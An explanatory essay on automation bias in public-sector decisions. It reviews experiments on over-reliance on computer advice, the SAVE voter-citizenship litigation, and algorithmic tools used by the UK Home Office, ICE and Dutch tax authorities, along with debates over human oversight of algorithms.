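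Another exclusion covers matches by the Department of Health and Human Services to find potential fraud, waste and abuse. It may apply to the federal government's decision in October 2026 to halt health-insurance subsidies for about 189,000 people whom it had flagged as dead or doubly covered. The Act seems to require verification and notice before such a step, unless the halt was based on one of the department's fraud matches. Even then, the constitutional guarantee of due process would apply.

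The total of 189,000 cannot be used to work out what share of the flags were correct. If 5% were wrong, 9,450 people lost help they were entitled to, and some may have been unable to pay the full premium while they sorted out the error. The two groups also need separate error figures. A false report of death may come from a mistyped number and is easy to disprove once somebody speaks to the person. A false report of double coverage may well come from an outdated record, because a person can leave one insurance programme before its files show the change.

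### SAVE in the courts

The 1988 Act probably does not protect voters either, because a place on the electoral roll is neither cash nor in-kind assistance. Opponents of the new SAVE system asked a court to enforce the Act, among many other claims, but the judge found it unnecessary to decide that claim. Her judgment in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the system changed.

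Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that benefit offices could check the immigration status of noncitizens. For almost four decades, officials looked up one person at a time, generally with a number from DHS's immigration files, which most people born in the United States do not have. In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials a way to verify voters' citizenship. By 22 May, DHS had launched a version that searched Social Security records and accepted lists of voters. DHS published no notice of the change until October, after opponents had sued. In internal reviews, it had described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and had warned that poor Social Security data could lead to false results.

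A SAVE check begins with the SSA's records. If these do not confirm that the voter is a citizen, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems, and an analyst then reviews any unresolved case, using paper files if necessary. This may amount to real verification for some voters. But SAVE can make the further searches only if it has a DHS number for the voter, from the state or the SSA. Otherwise it stops and asks the state for the number. The district court observed that state and local agencies probably do not have it.

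Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that Texas ran its 18 million registered voters through SAVE in the autumn of 2025. The system flagged more than 2,700 of them, or about one in 6,700. One was Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) reports that officials removed him from the rolls after he did not reply in time to a letter telling him to prove his citizenship. Another Texan, a naturalised citizen, lost her registration without knowing it. Two others kept theirs by sending proof within the 30 days allowed.

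Missouri acted even sooner. Its Secretary of State, Denny Hoskins, had his office direct local clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters before anyone had verified the results. When a reporter asked whether this was a problem, he said it was a "good point", according to The Texas Tribune. DHS also receives the flagged names for possible criminal investigation.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set the new system aside. She held that it violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing certain records, the Privacy Act's limits on data sharing and public notice requirements, and the general requirement that agencies act reasonably. She did not decide the separate claims that the data were too inaccurate to satisfy the Privacy Act, so her judgment does not establish how reliable a record must be before an official may act on it.

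DHS switched off the new features, but in July a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under its settlement with those states. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's order during the appeal, and the government turned to the Supreme Court.

Solicitor General Sauer argued in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that SAVE disqualifies nobody. He said it only tells a state whether the federal government can confirm someone's citizenship, and never asserts that a person is not a citizen. If it cannot confirm citizenship, it prompts the state to obtain proof from the voter or supply more information, and the state decides what to do. By this argument, the state is responsible for any wrongful cancellation.

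This fairly describes the software and the standard agreement that states sign. On this reading, though, a flag is a gap in the federal files, and the state still has to find out whether the voter is a citizen. Writing to the voter achieves that only if the voter answers. Nel lost his registration because he did not answer, although his silence added nothing to what Texas already knew about his citizenship. The D.C. Circuit had also doubted that the states' role separates DHS from the outcome, since states run their lists through SAVE expecting to use what it returns. In the same application, according to NPR, Sauer described the 28,635 flagged voters as potential noncitizens, which goes further than saying that SAVE could not confirm their citizenship.

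The Supreme Court sided with the government on 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. Federal law bars states from removing voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election but permits individual inquiries. The majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order stopped DHS from helping with those inquiries. Justice Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens who might lose their registration or have to prove their citizenship before voting. The majority's argument is strongest when an official has a question about one particular voter, but the stay suspended the whole order, including the part that blocked bulk searches.

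The stay lasts until the appeal ends and, if the losing side asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, until the Court resolves that request and any review that follows. It does not finally settle whether the system is lawful. The Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) showed no further step by late November.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's December study found SAVE unreliable but valuable as an initial screen, according to Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026). This supports using SAVE to confirm most voters' citizenship without troubling them, but the study's lead author said its few flags need to be "carefully vetted with additional information". The finding may not hold everywhere, because the checks had come mainly from Republican-controlled states, according to AP's *Critics fear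 a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program* (2026). A smaller share of flags would probably be correct in a state with more naturalised citizens and equally few noncitizens on its rolls.

In a companion report, the think tank suggested that Congress adapt a different database, which the SSA built in 2004 to verify new voters' details. The database does not yet check citizenship, but Stella writes that the think tank considers it potentially more accurate than SAVE. However, if the citizenship data came from the SSA's existing files, the new check would flag many of the same naturalised citizens.

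## What automation bias is and what experiments show

Checking a flag against a second record protects people only if officials look at that record and are willing to believe it over the flag. Psychologists began studying this kind of choice in the 1990s, at first with pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who ran many of the early experiments, attributed automation bias to people relying on a computer's cues instead of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

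The bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An official who stops Nora Byrne's Child Benefit because of the travel match, when her payslips are a few clicks away, makes a commission error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system did not report. If a family that moved to France writes to HMRC from Lyon, an official who ignores the address because no flag has appeared makes an omission error. Omission errors can also hurt people who have been flagged. If the software usually marks doubtful matches, an official may assume Nora's match is sound because her file has no such mark.

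Complacency is a lapse of attention in someone who assumes that all is well. It can cause omission errors, but it can occur without a computer, and it doesn't explain why an official who has read Nora's payslips would still stop her payment.

Anchoring is the tendency to be drawn towards the first figure one sees, whether it comes from a person or a computer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, measures reliance on a computer by how far people move from their own estimate towards the computer's. For example, a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees the computer's figure of 40% and settles on 35%. She has moved three quarters of the way. The study counts automation bias separately, and only when a person's own estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold but their final estimate, made after seeing the computer's, is on the wrong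 side. If the true figure is 20%, this pathologist's change would count as automation bias.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject an algorithm's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

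### When following the system is good judgment

Suppose a system issues 1,000 flags, 95% of them are right, and an official acts on them all. Fifty of the flags are wrong. But if the official's own hunches are right only 80% of the time, overruling flags on a hunch would cause more errors, so following them all is sensible.

Suppose the official can also run a payroll search, which finds a recent British payslip for 45 of the 50 people wrongly flagged and for 19 of the 950 rightly flagged. An official who clears everyone with a payslip makes 24 mistakes instead of 50, and only five of them stop an eligible family's money. Whether skipping the search shows bias depends on how long it takes and how often it changes the result. Skipping a two-minute search that would prevent 45 wrongful suspensions is hard to defend, but skipping one that takes a day and almost never changes the result might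 be reasonable.

The bias is clearest when an official has seen the payslip and still follows the flag. Of the 64 flagged people with payslips, 45 are wrongly flagged, so the flags are right only 30% of the time for them. An official who stops the payment because "the system is 95% accurate" is applying an average across all cases to someone whose payslip makes the flag less likely to be right.

Following a wrong flag is weak evidence of automation bias by itself, since a careful official with no other information would do the same. Experimenters mostly count errors, because they cannot see how a person weighed the evidence. These error counts are the strongest evidence of bias when participants had easy access to better evidence and knew it.

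### The cockpit experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on four years of work with Mosier, describes an experiment that met this condition. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges and pressing buttons when events occurred. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always right.

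On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the map or a gauge contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. The aid helped them more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt them on the other twelve. An agency could truthfully say such an aid had made its staff more accurate, but more of their remaining mistakes would occur where the aid was wrong. If it was wrong because of missing ferry records, those mistakes would keep affecting the same sort of family.

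On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, but their average guesses were about 81% for the announcements and 82% for the instructions. People can evidently rely too much on a system even when they underestimate its reliability. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of the wrong ones, so a low opinion of the aid offered some protection.

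Later reviewers have generally accepted that automation bias exists and tried to find out when it is large. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds in a benefits office, staff may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes after the agency improves its matching.

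### Why people rely on a system too much

One explanation for automation bias is that people want to save effort. A flag gives the official an answer before they have done any work. Checking takes time, and if most flags are right, most checks only confirm the flag. After a few hundred such checks, checking feels like a waste of time, and the official does it less carefully or stops. This would also explain why accurate systems lead to more errors of this kind.

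People may also treat the computer as an authority. An official who sees a payslip that contradicts a flag may assume the computer has information the payslip lacks. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds. Their belief was partly true, so this deference is hard to correct just by telling people they are mistaken.

A third mechanism is divided attention. Someone with several things to watch may stop checking whatever the computer seems to monitor, to focus on the rest. Skitka's results fit this only in part. Students with the aid missed more on the gauges and map, but they steered no better than students without it and found the work no easier, so it isn't clear where their attention went.

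Finally, people may feel less responsible when a machine does part of the task. The official may think that the department that sent the match has vouched for it, while that department expects the official to check it. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" also made more errors. But they answered after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

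### Two large recent experiments

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether extra effort discourages people from correcting a computer. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each paired with a figure supposedly produced by an AI system. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

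People who had the extra work of supplying a correction rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI written with guidance from more than 100 experts, includes this result but leaves out that accuracy did not fall. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. People with the extra work also rejected fewer correct figures, which roughly offset the additional wrong ones they let through. The extra work seems to have made them more reluctant to reject any figure, whether right or wrong.

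For an official handling flags, these two errors would not cancel out in the same way. If clearing a flag requires a written justification and acting on it requires only a click, the office will clear fewer people. Those it doesn't clear will include both ineligible people and people like Nora.

Participants who liked AI missed more of its mistakes than sceptics did, although Beck and colleagues had data on the attitudes of only 1,230 participants. The type of mistake made a larger difference. People caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though they had seen the rules in a tutorial and could read them at the bottom of each screen. Similarly, a benefits official would probably spot a wrong date of birth at once but be less likely to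 notice that a missing return flight does not prove emigration.

This experiment cannot show how much of the poor performance was due to automation bias, because nobody did the task without suggestions. The task was hard, and many participants may have accepted wrong figures because they could not spot the errors. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average.

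Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were also 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when every feature was visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%.

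These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where its advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for skill, age, sex, and knowledge of and views on AI. These rates are a better guide to what happens to someone a system has wrongly flagged.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may account for the difference, but they could not test this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

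The cadets' use of information about the adviser is better evidence of good judgment. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public made no such distinction. Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias here may be a readiness to take advice from anyone. The full survey of 9,000 adults, from which the researchers drew the public sample, did find a significant difference between the AI and the human analyst.

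The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their aversion to algorithms. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who kept their first answer because the advice agreed with it.

### Experts at their own work

Students and paid online workers have little reason to care whether they are right, and experts might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. When studies of this type did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker than in other studies.

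Experienced professionals can show automation bias even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of each gap may reflect help from the right suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

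Pathologists resisted AI errors much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The mammogram researchers planted their errors, whereas the pathology AI made its own, and some of these may have been obvious to a specialist. An expert's advantage probably depends on whether the case contains signs of the mistake. An official reviewing Nora's flag would see few such signs, because every entry in her travel record is correct.

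Expertise can also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians, after several months of working with AI, became worse at detecting tumours without it. An official who has only handled flagged cases may never have learned what a normal case looks like.

### Advice from language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons and references for their advice, which could help people spot a mistake or make it more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues found signs of both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). In their study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, looked at a language model's answer and its sources, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

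In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so those the model had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that a wrong flag may be harder to resist when it comes with flight records that appear to confirm it.

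Other trials suggest that doctors ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. Overruling a good system also leads to mistakes, and a remedy that only makes people more suspicious would lead to more of them.

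Some evidence from ordinary practice is reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably tell which notes were written by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient and which by doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. It is little evidence of whether they would catch a wrong assessment, because accepting a few bad suggestions among many good ones would barely change the notes.

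### Which remedies work

Skitka tested the simplest remedy, telling people to check, in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second crew member did not help either, though that person also had arithmetic problems to solve and might have caught more errors without them.

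Training about the bias itself worked better. Students who learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and how the two errors arise, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

Making people accountable has had less effect than one might expect. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so an agency cannot assume that telling staff they will answer for their mistakes would have the same effect. Beck and colleagues found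 that offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence and most people could not expect to win it.

Another idea is to have people judge a case before they see the computer's answer. Bengio and colleagues report that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract the influence of a first suggestion. But the physicians in Chanda's study and the cadets at West Point all answered first, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so their results don't establish how much answering first helped. The method is also hard to apply to flags, because the flag is usually why the official opened the file. An agency could mix flagged files with unflagged ones and hide which were which, but its staff would then have many more files to read.

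Explaining automated advice has not reliably stopped people from following it when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Explanations may help people who use them to look for mistakes, but they also give hurried readers another reason to agree.

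A system can also withhold its output when its confidence is low, which engineers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with hospital clinicians, found that this reduced the harm overall but led to more false negatives, possibly because some clinicians took the missing output as reassurance, which would be an omission error. The trade-off might be worthwhile for benefit flags, since a missed case usually costs the state some money, while a wrongful suspension can leave a family without money.

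Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its employees for over-reliance. A benefits agency could mix some flags it knows are wrong into the normal workload and count how many its staff clear. Beck and colleagues would separate the two jobs that their experiment combined, so that one person decides whether the computer is wrong and another works out the right answer. A benefits official who doubted a flag could then say so without doing the extra paperwork.

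## What officials do with flags in practice

Most participants in those experiments were students, paid online workers or clinicians. A public official works through a queue of files, answers to a manager, and decides about people whose names and nationalities appear on the first page. These conditions could increase over-reliance on a computer, but they could also reduce it, because an official who has handled hundreds of similar cases may recognise a bad flag.

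### Advice from a computer and advice from an expert

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments from the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about a person, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, then compared how readily each group followed it. The first two studies had 605 and 904 participants from the general public, in a setting where citizens can act as decision-makers. The third had 1,345 civil servants. The researchers found no evidence in any of the three studies that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

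They describe this as finding no automation bias, but they tested only whether people defer more to a computer than to a human adviser. If 60% of participants followed the algorithm against the evidence and 60% followed the expert against the same evidence, the difference would be zero, even though most people in both groups had accepted a prediction they had good reason to doubt. Similarly, the official ignored Nora Byrne's payslips, whether or not he or she would also have ignored them if a colleague had reported her. The comparison is still useful to an agency, because if officials defer equally to both, replacing the software with human tip-offs will not help.

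Every participant also saw the contradicting evidence, so the study could test whether people ignore such evidence but not whether they would look for it. Failure to look was the larger problem at HMRC. Participants judged an invented case, with no backlog and nobody's income at stake.

The second study also tested selective adherence by varying the ethnic background of the person in the case. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it agreed with a stereotype about that person's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make this worse, because a seemingly neutral score could give people a respectable reason to act on a prejudice and make them feel less responsible for the result. They found no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert, but this is limited evidence that the two have the same effect, because an experiment needs far more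 people to detect a change in a bias than to detect the bias itself.

Selective adherence can produce discrimination even if the software treats every group alike. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 families with Dutch surnames and 100 with Moroccan surnames. If officials clear 40 of the first group but only 20 of the second, 60 Dutch-named families and 80 Moroccan-named families lose money they were entitled to. An auditor who examined only the software would miss this disparity.

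The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. While the researchers were preparing that study, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became a national controversy, and they suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but both the participants and the political climate had changed since the second study. Civil servants might have been less prone to the bias all along, or might have guessed the purpose of a survey about a member of a minority and answered carefully. If the scandal explains the result, its effect may fade as people forget it.

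### When the reviewer has a full file

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which, unlike in a survey, officials' decisions counted. It took place within the admissions process of a selective American university and covered 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 that estimated the applicant's chance of admission, based on past decisions. The researchers had built two models with the same inputs but slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

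This avoided the unfairness of deliberately showing officers a worse score than an applicant deserved, because neither score was known to be the worse one. If officers had followed the score, admission would have depended partly on an arbitrary choice between two models. But a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission, even where the models disagreed substantially.

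The result is good evidence that experts in a real institution can treat a score as one piece of information among many. But every application came with a score, so the experiment does not show how the officers would have decided without one. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and school records to read, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. A benefits official may have little to read besides the flag, so the result applies more to well-informed reviewers than to HMRC's temporary staff.

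The European Commission's Joint Research Centre obtained a more worrying result with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The participants were not public officials, but officials would face the same difficulty. A recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable by itself. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the recommendations for many women with those for many men, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot do.

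Lee and colleagues review studies of American courts, which also give mixed results. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but they were lenient towards young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk, and they used the scores less over time. The studies suggest that reliance depends a good deal on the office and the task, so a figure from one agency is a poor guide to reliance in another.

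### Colour ratings for visas and marriages

The Home Office began using a "streaming" tool in 2015 to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. According to ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*, the department said the tool allocated applications and did not decide them. Government inspectors found that officials refused a much larger share of red applications than of green ones.

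That difference could arise because the tool is good at picking out weak applications, or because a red rating makes officials look harder for reasons to refuse. Following up the applicants would not show which explanation is right, because people who are refused a visa cannot show that they would have obeyed its conditions. The ratings could also become self-confirming. If an office refuses most red-rated applicants from one country, and then treats those refusals as evidence that the country's applicants are risky, its ratings and decisions will continue to agree whatever the applicants are like.

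Two campaign groups, Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, brought a legal challenge alleging that the tool discriminated by nationality. Kelly reported in *Home Office Scraps ‘Racist’ Visa Application Algorithm* that the Home Secretary suspended it from 7 August 2020 pending a redesign. Because of the suspension, the court did not rule on whether officials had actually decided for themselves.

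The Home Office also uses red and green ratings to decide which couples to investigate for a sham marriage, one entered into to gain immigration status. The software is a random forest, which combines many decision trees learned from past cases. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent years finding out how it worked, according to an article published by the Legal Action Group. An official equality assessment listed eight criteria but disclosed only two, the couple's age difference and their shared travel. The Home Office acknowledged that bias in the historical data was a continuing concern. The First-tier Tribunal later dismissed an appeal for disclosure of the criteria.

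The assessment also seemed to indicate that staff had not looked at every red referral before an investigation began. In 2023 the department said that staff had been required to review every one manually since at least the end of 2021. This is an improvement, since a person can now stop an investigation before it starts. The protection this gives depends on how many red referrals staff reject and whether they reject the right ones. If the historical data led the software to flag couples because of their nationalities, and the reviewers learned the job from the same past cases, they may well find those flags convincing.

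### The Home Office's case-prioritising tool

In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published a report on AI in the immigration system. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) draws on interviews and on Home Office documents released under freedom of information law. Chiusi calls one of the systems he describes, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), opaque. He also says that officials have routinely cited national security to withhold or redact information about the use of AI in immigration. Pete Wishart, a member of Parliament quoted in the Open Rights Group's *New report*, argued that asylum seekers cannot challenge a system's mistakes unless they know it was used.

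The Home Office had given its own account two years earlier, during a freedom of information dispute. The account appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British information regulator. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action a caseworker should consider next. The caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. The department said it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, set no targets for how many they accepted, and tested a random sample of data from its rules every year. Accepting a recommendation did not trigger the action, because staff still had to enter it in another system. The tool did not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

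The Commissioner accepted this description. But he was deciding whether the department could keep some details secret, so he did not need to establish how carefully caseworkers considered each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the user guides and training materials. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, these showed that caseworkers had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and had longer to change their minds about a rejection than about an acceptance. The group asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations because it was less work. In August 2025 it complained to the Commissioner that these features were "design nudges" towards acceptance, according to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

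Both accounts can be true, because a manager can sincerely encourage staff to reject bad recommendations while the software makes rejection slower. The Home Office may have a good reason to ask why staff reject a recommendation, since the answers could reveal a faulty rule. But the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that extra work of this kind makes people less willing to reject anything, including mistakes. Asking for a short reason whether staff accept or reject a recommendation would keep the information and remove the difference in effort. It would not guarantee careful review, because staff could paste the same sentence into every acceptance.

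The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before someone can exchange the tag for a device not fixed to the body. At regular reviews, according to Privacy International, the official can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or move the person to the other device. An official who thought someone needed no tracking would have no way to record that view.

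The Home Office used this tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. How thoroughly officials could study each file depends on how many of them shared the work, so the total is weak evidence of the reviews' quality without staff numbers.

### When the institution has already chosen

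Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains immigrants in the United States, has used risk assessment software since the early 2010s to help officers decide whether to hold somebody while their case proceeds. The software rates the danger a person might pose and the chance that they will abscond. It could originally recommend release, but ICE removed that option in 2017. From 2013 to mid-2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated as low risk, according to figures in the lawsuit *Velesaca v. Decker*. Afterwards, it released only about 3%.

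Officers who detained nearly everyone before the change would have departed from the tool very often. When they detained nearly everyone afterward, they agreed with the tool, though their view of the people in front of them might not have changed. The departure rate can therefore change because an agency has rewritten the tool's recommendations. The New York figures look more like the effect of a detention policy than of officers trusting a computer too much, since the people in question had low risk ratings.

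The Dutch tax authorities used a risk model for childcare benefits that included nationality as a criterion. Officials checked high-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave no reasons for the scores, as Amnesty International documented in 2021. An official who knows that an address may be false can look for a tenancy agreement, but one who knows only that the risk is high has to search the whole file for something wrong. A complicated family budget will usually contain a discrepancy or two.

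Because the score came without an explanation, reviewers also could not see that nationality had influenced it, so they could not discount that improper reason. A reviewer who already distrusted foreign applicants could take the score as independent support for that distrust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider the scandal an illustration of the biases they studied. But it does not show how much of the harm came from the reviewers, because the model had selected families unfairly before any official opened a file.

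### Bias, sound agreement and pressure

Suppose two benefit offices, in Leeds and Hull, each receive 100 flags and stop payments in 90 of those cases. In Leeds, 90 of the flags are right, and officials clear the ten families who were wrongly flagged. In Hull, only 60 are right, so officials stop payments to at least 30 eligible families. Both offices accept 90% of flags, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether officials are agreeing with an accurate tool or failing to correct an inaccurate one.

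The reason is not clear from the Hull figures. Some officials may have seen a payslip and trusted the flag instead, which would be automation bias. Others may have believed the payslip but followed the flag because they had four minutes for each file, or a manager who questioned every clearance. Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to follow the flag, as it does for an officer deciding whether to detain someone. An official may be blamed for clearing a family that later turns out to be in Spain, but a family that wrongly loses its money may never complain.

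An agency could test whether its flags are right by checking every case in a random sample against independent evidence, including the cases that officials cleared. Relying on appeals would miss errors in the cases of people who gave up. To test whether the flag itself influences officials, the agency could give the same files to a second group of officials without showing them the flag. If both groups reach the same decisions, the flag adds little to what is already in the file. If they differ, the independent check would show which group was right more often.

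Separating bias from pressure requires changing the working conditions. The agency could give some officials, chosen at random, twice as long for each file, or let them clear people without a supervisor's approval. If they then catch many more wrong flags, pressure was at least part of the problem. The effect of extra time would be harder to interpret, because people with less time also have more reason to rely on a shortcut. The agency could therefore ask officials to record anonymously what they believe about a case before they decide it. If an official writes "probably still in Belfast" and then stops the payment, the reason is not that they trust the computer too much.

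Training about automation bias would not help that official. In the Leeds office it might do harm, if it persuaded staff to overrule correct flags. Frequent overruling does not prove good judgment. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's study of a bail reform in Kentucky, where a risk score set a recommended default. Judges more often overrode the default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

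### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that such policies can make matters worse, starting from the observation that governments treat human oversight as what makes a risky tool acceptable. The Home Office's account of IPIC fits this description. Asked how it made sure that the tool did not recommend people incorrectly, the department mentioned its annual tests and added that the "final decision always rests with the caseworker".

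Green then argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They follow wrong advice, overrule good advice, and sometimes do either in a discriminatory way. The experiments on automation bias support him, as does a study by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

The best evidence against this premise comes from American child welfare offices, where call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when the score it showed them was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. In a related study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates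 at which the office investigated reports about Black and white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

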